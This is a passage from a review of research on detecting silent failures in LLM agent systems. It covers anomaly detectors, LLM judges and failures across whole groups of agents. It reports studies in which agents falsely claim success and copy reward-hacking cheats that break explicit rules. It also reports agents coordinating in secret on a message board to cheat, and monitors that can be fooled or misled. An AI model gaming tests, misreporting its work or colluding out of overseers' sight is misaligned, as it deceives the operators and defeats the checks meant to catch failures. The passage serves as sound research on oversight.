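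Search loops were also twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so they partly reflect task difficulty. The lack of a recognised test in a run's last few steps, another plausible warning sign, was more common in successful runs (63%) than in failed runs (58%).

Warnings about loops, tool errors and similar signs did better in the question-answering pipeline built by Li and colleagues. They appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs and in 27 of the 98 runs that produced an answer the orchestrator marked as usable. But a "failed" run was one that ended without a usable answer, which an operator can see anyway. We can't tell from these counts how well the warnings would pick out wrong answers among the 98.

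### How far simple measurements go

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers and ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model. It used a stricter definition of success, counting a run as successful only if the database ended in the correct state, regardless of the agent's closing message.

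The agent succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Most failures were omissions, in which it stopped early and left the task undone. It often handed the customer to a human, so some of these failures are less silent than a false claim of success.

The researchers evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

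| What the detector measures | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Repeated calls and content | 0.67 | – | – |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.62 | – | – |
| Difference in text from successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Difference in the model's internal state from successful runs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

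Counting steps worked at least as well as a reimplementation of the method in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025), which first looks for repeated calls and then checks whether their content is also similar. The first stage found repeated calls in only 27% of failed runs, and an agent that gives up early can fail without repeating any.

Length is an imperfect sign of failure because failed runs are longer than successful ones in some collections and shorter in others. Failed airline runs were longer, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. Failed coding runs were usually longer in the collection that Shu and colleagues studied, but shorter in the one that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used in *CatchBench*.

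Zhao and colleagues also show how length can make a complicated detector look better than it is. They added features describing how the steps in a run depended on one another. These features raised the AUROC by 0.147 when the effect of run size was modelled as a straight line, but the gain disappeared when the effect was allowed to follow a curve.

### Comparing a run with successful ones

Naagarajan and Streif's best detector uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. It records them just before each step and works out how far they are from those in successful runs:

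*z* = √(the average of ((*h* − *μ*) / *σ*)² over all the activations)

Here *h* is one activation at the current step, and *μ* and *σ* are that activation's mean and standard deviation in successful runs. The run's score is the largest *z* of any step. The method needs no examples of failure, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally don't have.

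Some of its success came from differences in length, and removing that effect lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.68. In a separate comparison limited to runs without tool errors, the AUROC was 0.62. That is probably the fairest estimate for silent failures, and only modestly better than guessing.

The method also had some success detecting semantic failures. On school mathematics problems, where a failure was a confident wrong answer, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across four models.

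Comparing the text of runs was less reliable. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the researchers changed the model that played the customer, even though the agent stayed the same. An operator could see a similar fall if customers began to write differently.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of runs fail silently, and a detector flags 97% of the failures and 5% of the good runs. In 10,000 runs:

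- 100 runs fail, and the detector flags 97 of them.
- 9,900 runs succeed, and the detector flags 495 of them.
- Of the 592 alarms, 97 are correct, which is about one in six.

In general, if a fraction *q* of runs fail, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of failures and a fraction *f* of good runs, the share of alarms that are correct is:

*rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The table applies this to the detectors above. The false-alarm rates for SVDD follow from the published precision and recall.

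| Detector | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Correct alarms if 5% of runs fail | Correct alarms if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 97% | 5% | 51% | 16% |
| SVDD, stock market | 96% | 3% | 60% | 23% |
| SVDD, research writing | 98% | 24% | 17% | 4% |
| Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector | 63% | 10% | 25% | 6% |

The SVDD rows are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that real silent failures are as easy to detect as the repeated calls and recorded errors in the IBM study. The problem doesn't show up in the test sets because most of their runs were failures (62% and 64% in the IBM study, and 87% in the data behind the last row).

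The true rate of silent failure varies a great deal between systems. In about 17% of their runs, Bai and colleagues found vulnerable code that had passed its tests. At that rate, about four in five of the example detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1% of runs failed silently, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred good runs for half of its alarms to be correct.

A detector can save work even if most of the runs it flags are fine. Reading the 592 flagged runs would uncover 97 failures, while reading 592 runs chosen at random would uncover about six. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. It would be a poor way to stop runs automatically, because most of the runs it stopped would have been fine.

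### When normal behaviour keeps changing

Agents' behaviour also changes for harmless reasons, such as a new model version or a different mix of customers, so a detector's reference for normal behaviour goes out of date. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choice of words more random, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.79. It recovered to 0.81 after they recalculated the reference from new successful runs.

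An operator might therefore recalculate the baseline every day, but this can hide a slow decline. Suppose runs take ten steps on average, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's average is three steps above the baseline. A fault then raises the average by 0.1 steps every day. With a fixed baseline, the detector raises an alarm after about 30 days. With a baseline averaged over the previous 14 days, the day's average is never more than 0.75 steps above the baseline, so the detector has still raised no alarm after 100 days, when runs take twice as many steps as they used to. Peer comparison can also hide a decline that all the agents share.

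Recalculating the baseline also requires knowing which recent runs succeeded. An unnoticed silent failure enters the baseline as a normal run. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by mixing failures into the reference set. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of the text comparison fell from 0.86 to 0.75, but that of the internal-state comparison hardly changed. They attribute this to the omissions, in which most steps look normal until the agent gives up. A fault that affected every step could distort the reference much more.

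An operator can reduce both problems by keeping a fixed set of runs whose results somebody has checked. Comparing new runs with this set, as well as with last week's runs, would expose the slow increase in steps. After a deliberate change, such as a new model, somebody would have to check a new set of runs.

### Which agent, and which step?

Once an operator knows that a run has failed, the trace may help locate the cause. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes this task from anomaly detection because it starts from a known failure. Locating the cause therefore can't uncover a silent failure, but it can help an engineer repair one that somebody has noticed.

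*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a standard test of this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best methods in that study named the right step in about 25% of the shorter runs and 9% of the longer ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the task to newer models:

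| Model | Right agent, shorter runs | Right step, shorter runs | Right agent, longer runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Zhao and colleagues found similar results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which identified the right step in 45% to 50% of the shorter runs. Identifying the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, and a model that picks the wrong step can still pick the right agent.

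A method can also score well at finding the step that caused a failure without reading the run. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. To find out why, they replayed failed runs and looked for the first point after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct database. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a point. In the others, the agent had not finished the task, so by convention the label went on the step where it gave up, usually the last. On the few failures with a verified decisive step, rules based on position did no better than chance.

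They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. On the shorter Who&When runs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, about as often as the best method in the original study. The best specialised system they list reaches 52%, so some methods get useful information from the trace.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a system called OAT to locate errors using only about 100 successful runs. OAT models how a language model's internal state normally develops during a run and flags steps that depart from this pattern. On tool-use tasks, it scored 0.44 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5, but two much older one-class methods scored 0.41. On Who&When, fewer than one in five of the steps OAT flagged matched the labelled error.

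The labels may also be wrong. People blamed the wrong agent in most of the Magentic-One runs that a content filter had stopped. A run may also have no single decisive step. Of the 143 agent traces that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% contained more than one error, and the average was four. An engineer who fixes only the step that a method identifies may leave the other errors in place.

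## Can a language model read the output and notice what is wrong?

A run can look normal by every measurement and still produce a false summary. To find the error, someone or something has to read the summary. In Wu's system the best reader was a person, but people can't read everything a busy pipeline produces, so operators often use an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. A judge can read any kind of text and doesn't need a rule written in advance for each task.

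The failures a judge can find depend on the information it receives. In the table, "environment" means the databases, files and programs that an agent acts on.

| What the judge receives | What it could find | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | A text that contradicts itself or common knowledge | A false claim that fits the rest of the text |
| The output and the trace | A claim that a tool's reply contradicts | A wrong reply that the agent repeated accurately |
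| The output and its sources | A claim that the sources don't support | An error in the sources |
| The final state of the environment | A booking that the agent announced but never made | A correct result that the agent reached by breaking the rules |

Some judges can also use tools to gather missing evidence before they decide. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts them with judges that are given only the text to judge.

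### How often do agents falsely claim success?

Advani measured false success in two collections of runs. The first came from τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, and contained 9,876 runs by models from eight families. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, meaning the database did not end in the required state. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, using lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot".

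| Service | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In total, 616 runs ended in a false claim of success, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. A person checked 200 of the labels and found that 91.5% were right.

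The telecom result may have occurred because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which might have made false claims harder to sustain. But telecom was the only service where the customer could do this, and it could differ from the others in many other ways.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, and that reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

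In the second collection, AppWorld, agents wrote code to manage simulated email, shopping and payment accounts. Each agent recorded "success" or "fail" in a database at the end, so Advani didn't have to interpret a closing message. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. They recorded 2,014 successes in all, so about 71% of their success claims were false. The agents used much older models than those in the first collection.

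### Could a judge tell which claims were false?

Advani gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from τ²-bench and asked them whether the agent had completed each task. The table shows each judge's AUROC for telling the two apart, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
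| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Step by step | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |

No combination exceeded 0.65. Advani also gave three of the judges the official task description, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, and the best result was then 0.632. Missing information wasn't the only problem, because a careful reader could have compared that list with the tool calls in the trace. However, none of the judges saw the final database.

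Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident wording as evidence of success. The judges gave confident closing messages much higher completion scores than messages that admitted failure. Some of that difference is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did little better when Advani removed the closing message, or everything the agent had written.

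In the same study, the best judge on AppWorld had an AUROC of only 0.54. This is weaker evidence against judges than it seems, because the test contained only failed runs. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored about 0.5.

Advani also compared the judges with a simple classifier trained on the words in labelled runs. When each flagged 10% of its runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's runs and 7% of the classifier's, so the judge could have found at most about 22% of them by flagging 10% of its runs.

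The classifier still did better on AUROC, which doesn't depend on that mix, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. But it needed labelled examples from the same kind of service. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

A model used as a judge can also flag too many runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif used a Mistral model to judge their 660 customer-service runs, and it labeled 99% of them failures. About 90% had failed, so it was usually right, but its verdicts hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance.

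In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second judge reviewed suspicious cases in which a first judge had given an agent credit. It found that the evidence did not support the credit in 143 of them. In some of these, the agent had written text that looked like a tool call without making one, and the first judge had accepted it as completed work.

All of these judges are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, the results show that asking a capable model "did this work?" is not enough to detect silent partial failures.

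### Wu's automated reader

Wu tried to automate the daily reading that had found most of the assistant's silent failures. The resulting observer runs every morning and reads the digests that other jobs have written. It first applies five fixed signals, each based on past incidents:

| Signal | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Pollution | Error codes or retry notices in text meant for the user |
| Credibility mismatch | "Research shows", or similar wording, about a blog or social media post |
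| Known fabrication | Exact phrases from earlier fabrications, such as the announcement of a release that never happened |
| Missing evidence label | A claim that one thing "is essentially" another, with no label for the strength of the evidence |
| Empty structure | The same filler at least three times, or headings with nothing under them |

If a signal fires, an LLM judge reads the digest. It checks whether sources support the claims, whether the text answers something nobody asked, whether it presents system errors as news, and whether it has the form of a report but no content. The judge must quote evidence for any problem it reports. A program then discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the digest. If none remain, the verdict becomes "clean".

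Wu introduced this rule after the observer wrongly reported that a digest was cut off. The observer had read only the first 2,000 characters, which ended in the middle of a word.

The rule prevents invented quotations, but a genuine quotation shows only that the digest contains the quoted words, not that they are false. The rule could also discard a valid complaint about an omission, because the judge can't quote missing text.

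Wu tested the fixed signals without the judge:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known patterns caught | 6 of 6 |
| Good digests wrongly flagged | 0 of 4 |
| New patterns caught | 0 of 4 |

The first result was almost guaranteed, because Wu had designed the signals around those incidents. It does show that the signals work, since each of the six cases went undetected when Wu switched off the relevant signal. The second result is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all good digests would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time. The new patterns included an invented conference acceptance and a system error described in ordinary words, with no error code to match.

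The judge might have recognised some of the new patterns, but in normal operation it would never have received them, because it runs only after a fixed signal fires. This avoids the cost of calling a model when no signal fires, but it limits the judge to text that already resembles a past failure.

Sixteen of Wu's 24 incidents left no text to read, so reading the output could not have caught them. Wu judged three of the other eight to be fully detectable by the observer and five to be partly detectable.

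Before looking at the trial data, Wu wrote down the conditions for letting the observer affect quality scores and send alerts. On its first live run, the observer misclassified repeated star ratings as filler, and Wu corrected the signal. It then raised no alarms in a 26-day trial or in the 12 recorded days of full use that followed, during which the judge never ran. Because there were no alarms, Wu reports the observer's precision as undefined.

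Nine days after that period ended, the operator noticed that a nightly digest contained an invented credibility label and rated a social media source too highly. The observer had missed both errors, and Wu added a sixth signal the same day. By 5 October there were 56 more daily records, none with an alarm, so the observer had caught no real defects in full use.

It also produced ten silent failures of its own. For example:

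- It looked for the list of jobs in the wrong places and spent five days scanning three disabled jobs.
- Its own tests wrote invented failures into its live records for about two months.
- On the first day of full use, its reports said that its verdicts affected the quality scores, but the program added them too late to have any effect.
- When the judge was 90% confident that an accusation was wrong, the report would have shown 90% confidence in the accusation.

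People found these mainly by reading the code and questioning the observer's reports. Wu's first draft listed eight failures, and a check against the system's change log found two more.

Wu concludes that the observer can take over the search for known failures, freeing people to look for new ones. The tests support this conclusion for the fixed signals but provide almost no evidence about the judge.

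### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges more directly by changing only what they could read. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

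The main comparison used 1,100 claims and three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Providing the documents made far more difference than changing the judge, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

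*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that using one model's judgement to justify another's is circular and that no improvement in the model can fix this. The results from Kumar and colleagues support the second claim when the judge has no source. But the same models did much better when they had a source, so the lack of independent evidence seems to matter more than the judge being a language model.

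Not every kind of extra information helped. For a set of news summaries, the researchers tried giving the judge the original article, a good summary written by a person, or both:

| What the judge received with the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| A person's summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a person's summary | 70% | 0.618 |

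Giving the judge the article helped only by reducing false alarms. Giving it the person's summary made it less accurate, probably because it flagged correct sentences about things the summary left out. But on questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped even more than the source. A known answer is therefore suitable for checking a probe task, but a good literature summary is a poor standard for judging another summary.

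In another test, a judge that read only the 11% of the source most similar to the claims found 98% as many errors as one that read the full source. Reading less saves money, but passages chosen for their similarity to a summary are unlikely to reveal what the summary omits.

Comments from a judge without the right evidence can damage good work. In a test of following instructions, answers initially met 84% of the requirements. They met 70% after a model revised them using comments from a judge that was not given the instructions, and 87% after the model was told to revise without any comments. Few operators would hide the whole task from a judge, but the comments did nearly as much damage when the judge had the user's request and lacked only the detailed requirements.

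### Judges that can inspect the environment

For tasks that change files or databases, a judge can look at the result directly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on 516 runs of web searches, file and database tasks, and office work. For the file, database and office tasks, they recreated the state in which the agent had left the system and let the judge inspect it with tools. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100:

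| Judge | Text only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Tools raised both scores by about 13 points, but the results were still far from reliable. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that approved everything would score about 67. The gains also varied greatly by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than two on database tasks, where one might expect direct inspection to help most.

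Judges do better when they can compare the final state with a known solution. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a judge compares the agent's database changes with those of a correct solution, while allowing for valid alternatives. The majority of three verdicts agreed with the final assessment in 97.5% of checks. This method works for probes and tests, but an operator has no correct solution for a customer's new request.

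A run can also have a serious fault even when its final state is correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for runs that reached the right result by the wrong procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when such runs no longer counted as successes. A judge needs the trace as well as the database to find these violations.

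### Why a judge can share the agent's error

Suppose that an agent's report is true in one case and false in another, but the judge receives exactly the same text both times. If it flags that text with probability *f*, it catches the false report with probability *f* and wrongly flags the true one with the same probability. Its balanced accuracy over the two cases is

(*f* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = 0.5

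whatever the value of *f*. A better model may know which case is more common, but it can't tell the two apart without further evidence. Kumar and colleagues make the same point using information theory.

In a pipeline, evidence often disappears before the judged agent starts work. For example, one agent in the security pipeline might summarise login records and leave out a login from an unfamiliar country. The next agent reads the summary and writes "benign". A judge that receives the summary and the verdict will probably agree, because the verdict follows from the summary. The judge needs the original login records, since adding the summary as a "source" makes the mistake look better supported.

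The same thing happens when a database ignores a filter and returns an inflated count. A judge that compares the agent's answer with the database's reply will find that they match exactly. Only a separate query, such as the counts that Dip and colleagues add, would expose the error.

A judge should be able to return "unknown" when the evidence needed to decide isn't available. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* allows a language model to interpret a state that is too unstructured for a fixed rule, and includes "unknown" among the possible answers.

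Original evidence doesn't guarantee an independent reading of it, since language models tend to make similar mistakes. The checker in *StateAct*, which never sees the agent's account of its work, found in one case that only 8 of 14 calendar events had reached the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder. Its final verdicts on 105 tasks were as follows:

| Final verdict | Task fully correct | Task flawed |
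|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

Eight of the checker's nine rejections were right, but it passed 68 of the 76 flawed results. About 28% of all tasks were fully correct, compared with 29% of those that passed, so a pass gave the operator almost no information. The checker was still useful earlier in the process. It sent 28 tasks back for correction at least once, and six of those ended in full success.

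Most of the flawed results that passed contained a wrong value or a misreading of the task. When the checker used the same files as the agent and interpreted the instruction the same way, it reached the same wrong answer. *StateAct* calls this a common-mode failure. Hiding the agent's explanation from the checker removed one source of shared error but not this one.

### When the judge finds the evidence and ignores it

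An agent's explanation is still worth hiding from the judge, because the judge may defer to what it reads even after checking the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges access to the agent's full trace and working environment. They then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's earlier one.

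In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. A language model judging the run confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed it. When given a note saying that the agent had left requirements unmet, the same judge confirmed the 200 rows again but failed the run. Across the experiments, false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a casual remark from someone who said they had "only skimmed" the run overturned about one in ten of them.

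In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then gave the verdict in the note instead. These judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated longer, so telling them to look harder may not help.

The notes were artificial, but similar messages occur naturally in pipelines. An earlier agent may write "verified", or a quick first check may label a run as suspicious. Brown and colleagues found that a note had about half as much influence when it appeared among the agent's own messages as when it was in the judge's instructions.

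The best remedy tested was one line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the line reduced the share of correct verdicts that a note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected from 30% to 12%. If the judge's own verdict is right in a fraction *a* of the cases where a note contradicts it, the line improves accuracy only when 13*a* is greater than 18(1 − *a*), which means *a* is above about 58%. On tasks where *a* is lower, the operator would do better to leave the line out.

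## What if every agent does its job and the group still causes harm?

Probes, runtime checks and judges are meant to find a faulty agent, tool or output, but some failures happen without one. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident at Google in which a deregistered monitor reported "0" for the resource usage of the system that manages user IDs. The quota system treated the zero as the expected load and cut the ID system's quota, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

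A retired monitor has nothing to measure, so reporting zero was reasonable, and the second system was supposed to reduce unused quotas. Tang and colleagues call this a cross-system interaction failure. Each system behaves correctly by its own specification, but a mismatch between them causes the failure.

### Correct systems that don't fit together

Another case involved Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates computing capacity in units called containers:

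1. Flink asked YARN for the containers it needed.
2. Every 500 milliseconds, it asked again for any it had not yet received.
3. When the request was large, YARN needed more than 500 milliseconds to respond.
4. Flink therefore requested the outstanding containers again, on top of the requests already waiting.
5. The extra requests overloaded YARN, and their number grew into the thousands.

Flink's programmers had assumed that YARN would respond within the interval, which YARN had never guaranteed. Although each request was valid, the total number of requests was absurdly high.

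Such mismatches caused 11 of the 55 cloud incidents that Tang and colleagues examined. They also studied 120 cases in open-source systems, of which 89 led to a crash, a hang or a failed job. A few were silent, including one in which the data-processing system Spark reported success for jobs that had failed on YARN. Like other collections of reported failures, this one probably understates the number of silent cases.

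Demirbas's objection to gray failure applies here too, since a complete specification would have covered the boundary between the systems. But each system had its own developers, and few tests crossed the boundary. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved a system it depends on.

Wu's assistant failed in this way when the agent wrote to a reserved file, which began 13 hours of silence. Agents that exchange prose have even less of a specification to rely on. Suppose one agent writes "no findings" because it had no files to examine, and the next takes this to mean the files were clean. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but the message has been misread much as Google's zero was.

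### Failures that outlast their trigger

A group of working parts can also get stuck when a temporary trigger overloads the system and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Retries are the most common sustaining effect. Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and normally gets 200. Callers wait one second for a reply and try up to three times. A brief network fault creates a backlog, so requests wait more than a second. Callers give up and send them again, which raises the load to as much as 600 a second. The service works at full speed, but on requests that callers have already abandoned, so the overload continues after the network recovers.

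*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers often had to discard requests to recover. Brooker (2021) objects that the original paper on metastable failures overstates how new the idea is, because control engineers and health-care researchers already knew of similar problems.

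Huang, Magnusson and colleagues emphasise goodput, the rate of useful work, which falls to almost nothing even though a monitor that counts processed requests would show a busy, productive service. Engineers can also look for the loops before release. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) does this by injecting faults and linking the effects that spread from one component to another.

It is unclear whether groups of agents get stuck in the same way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a model from statistical physics to predict tipping points at which a few adversarial agents shift a whole population, and the shift persists after those agents stop. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) took groups of agents sorting security alerts and added a minority that always argued for the same decision. But when they removed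 or replaced the minority, even after 30 rounds, the groups' average behaviour moved back towards its original level. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an average can hide individual groups that stayed stuck.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on how a group changes its members' behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

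Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most of these experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" or "rejected" based only on whether it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

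The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. About 80% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models that were not given the experimental condition confirmed them.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. That gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from live teammates, so problems that were easy to cheat on would have led to more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents who read it.

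Putting agents in a team had also changed their instructions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

A later experiment gives a cleaner estimate, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

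| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could read an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied more than GPT-5.5 did.

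These agents broke an explicit rule, so they weren't strictly doing their job. But testing each agent alone would have revealed little wrong with most of them, and the automatic check recorded their cheating as success.

### What rejecting a cheat achieved

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The copying rate was 96% when the cheat was labelled "accepted". Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced it to 68%.

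In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. It is uncertain how much seeing the cheats contributed, because the rate is far above the 7% for lone agents but about the same as the 33% in the first round of the team experiment, when agents had seen nobody's work.

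Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the large effect of changing the label. Agents can also learn a working method from the cheat, even if it is labeled "rejected". When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid did not test this.

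Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". A second warning reduced cheating further. In teams with one cheater whose cheat was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

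Cheating could carry over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the effect.

### Networks of 256 agents

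To study spread through a larger group, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256. Each agent could read its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

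Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments, in a setup meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that it is unclear how strongly the cheating spread, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

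### How peer comparison would isolate the honest agent

A monitor that compares agents with their peers treats a shift they all share as normal. In Vaid's teams, it could even flag an honest agent as the outlier. Suppose ten agents work on a problem with a faulty test, nine of them cheat, and the monitor gives each submission 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If the cheaters pass and the honest agent fails, the honest agent is the one whose score differs from its peers'.

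The honest agent scores 0 and its peers average 1, so its shortfall is 1. Each cheating agent scores 1 and its peers average 8/9, so its shortfall is about −0.11, which is also the median. With *MeshHeal*'s formula and its minimum spread of 0.10, the honest agent's score is:

*z* = (1 − (−0.11)) / 0.10 ≈ 11

*MeshHeal* isolates an agent at a *z* of 2, so if this pattern lasted, the system would remove the only agent that followed the rule. The cheating agents would each have a *z* of zero. Reviewers who recognised the cheat could prevent this, but only if they used a different standard from the one the agents had learned to satisfy.

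### Measuring influence between agents

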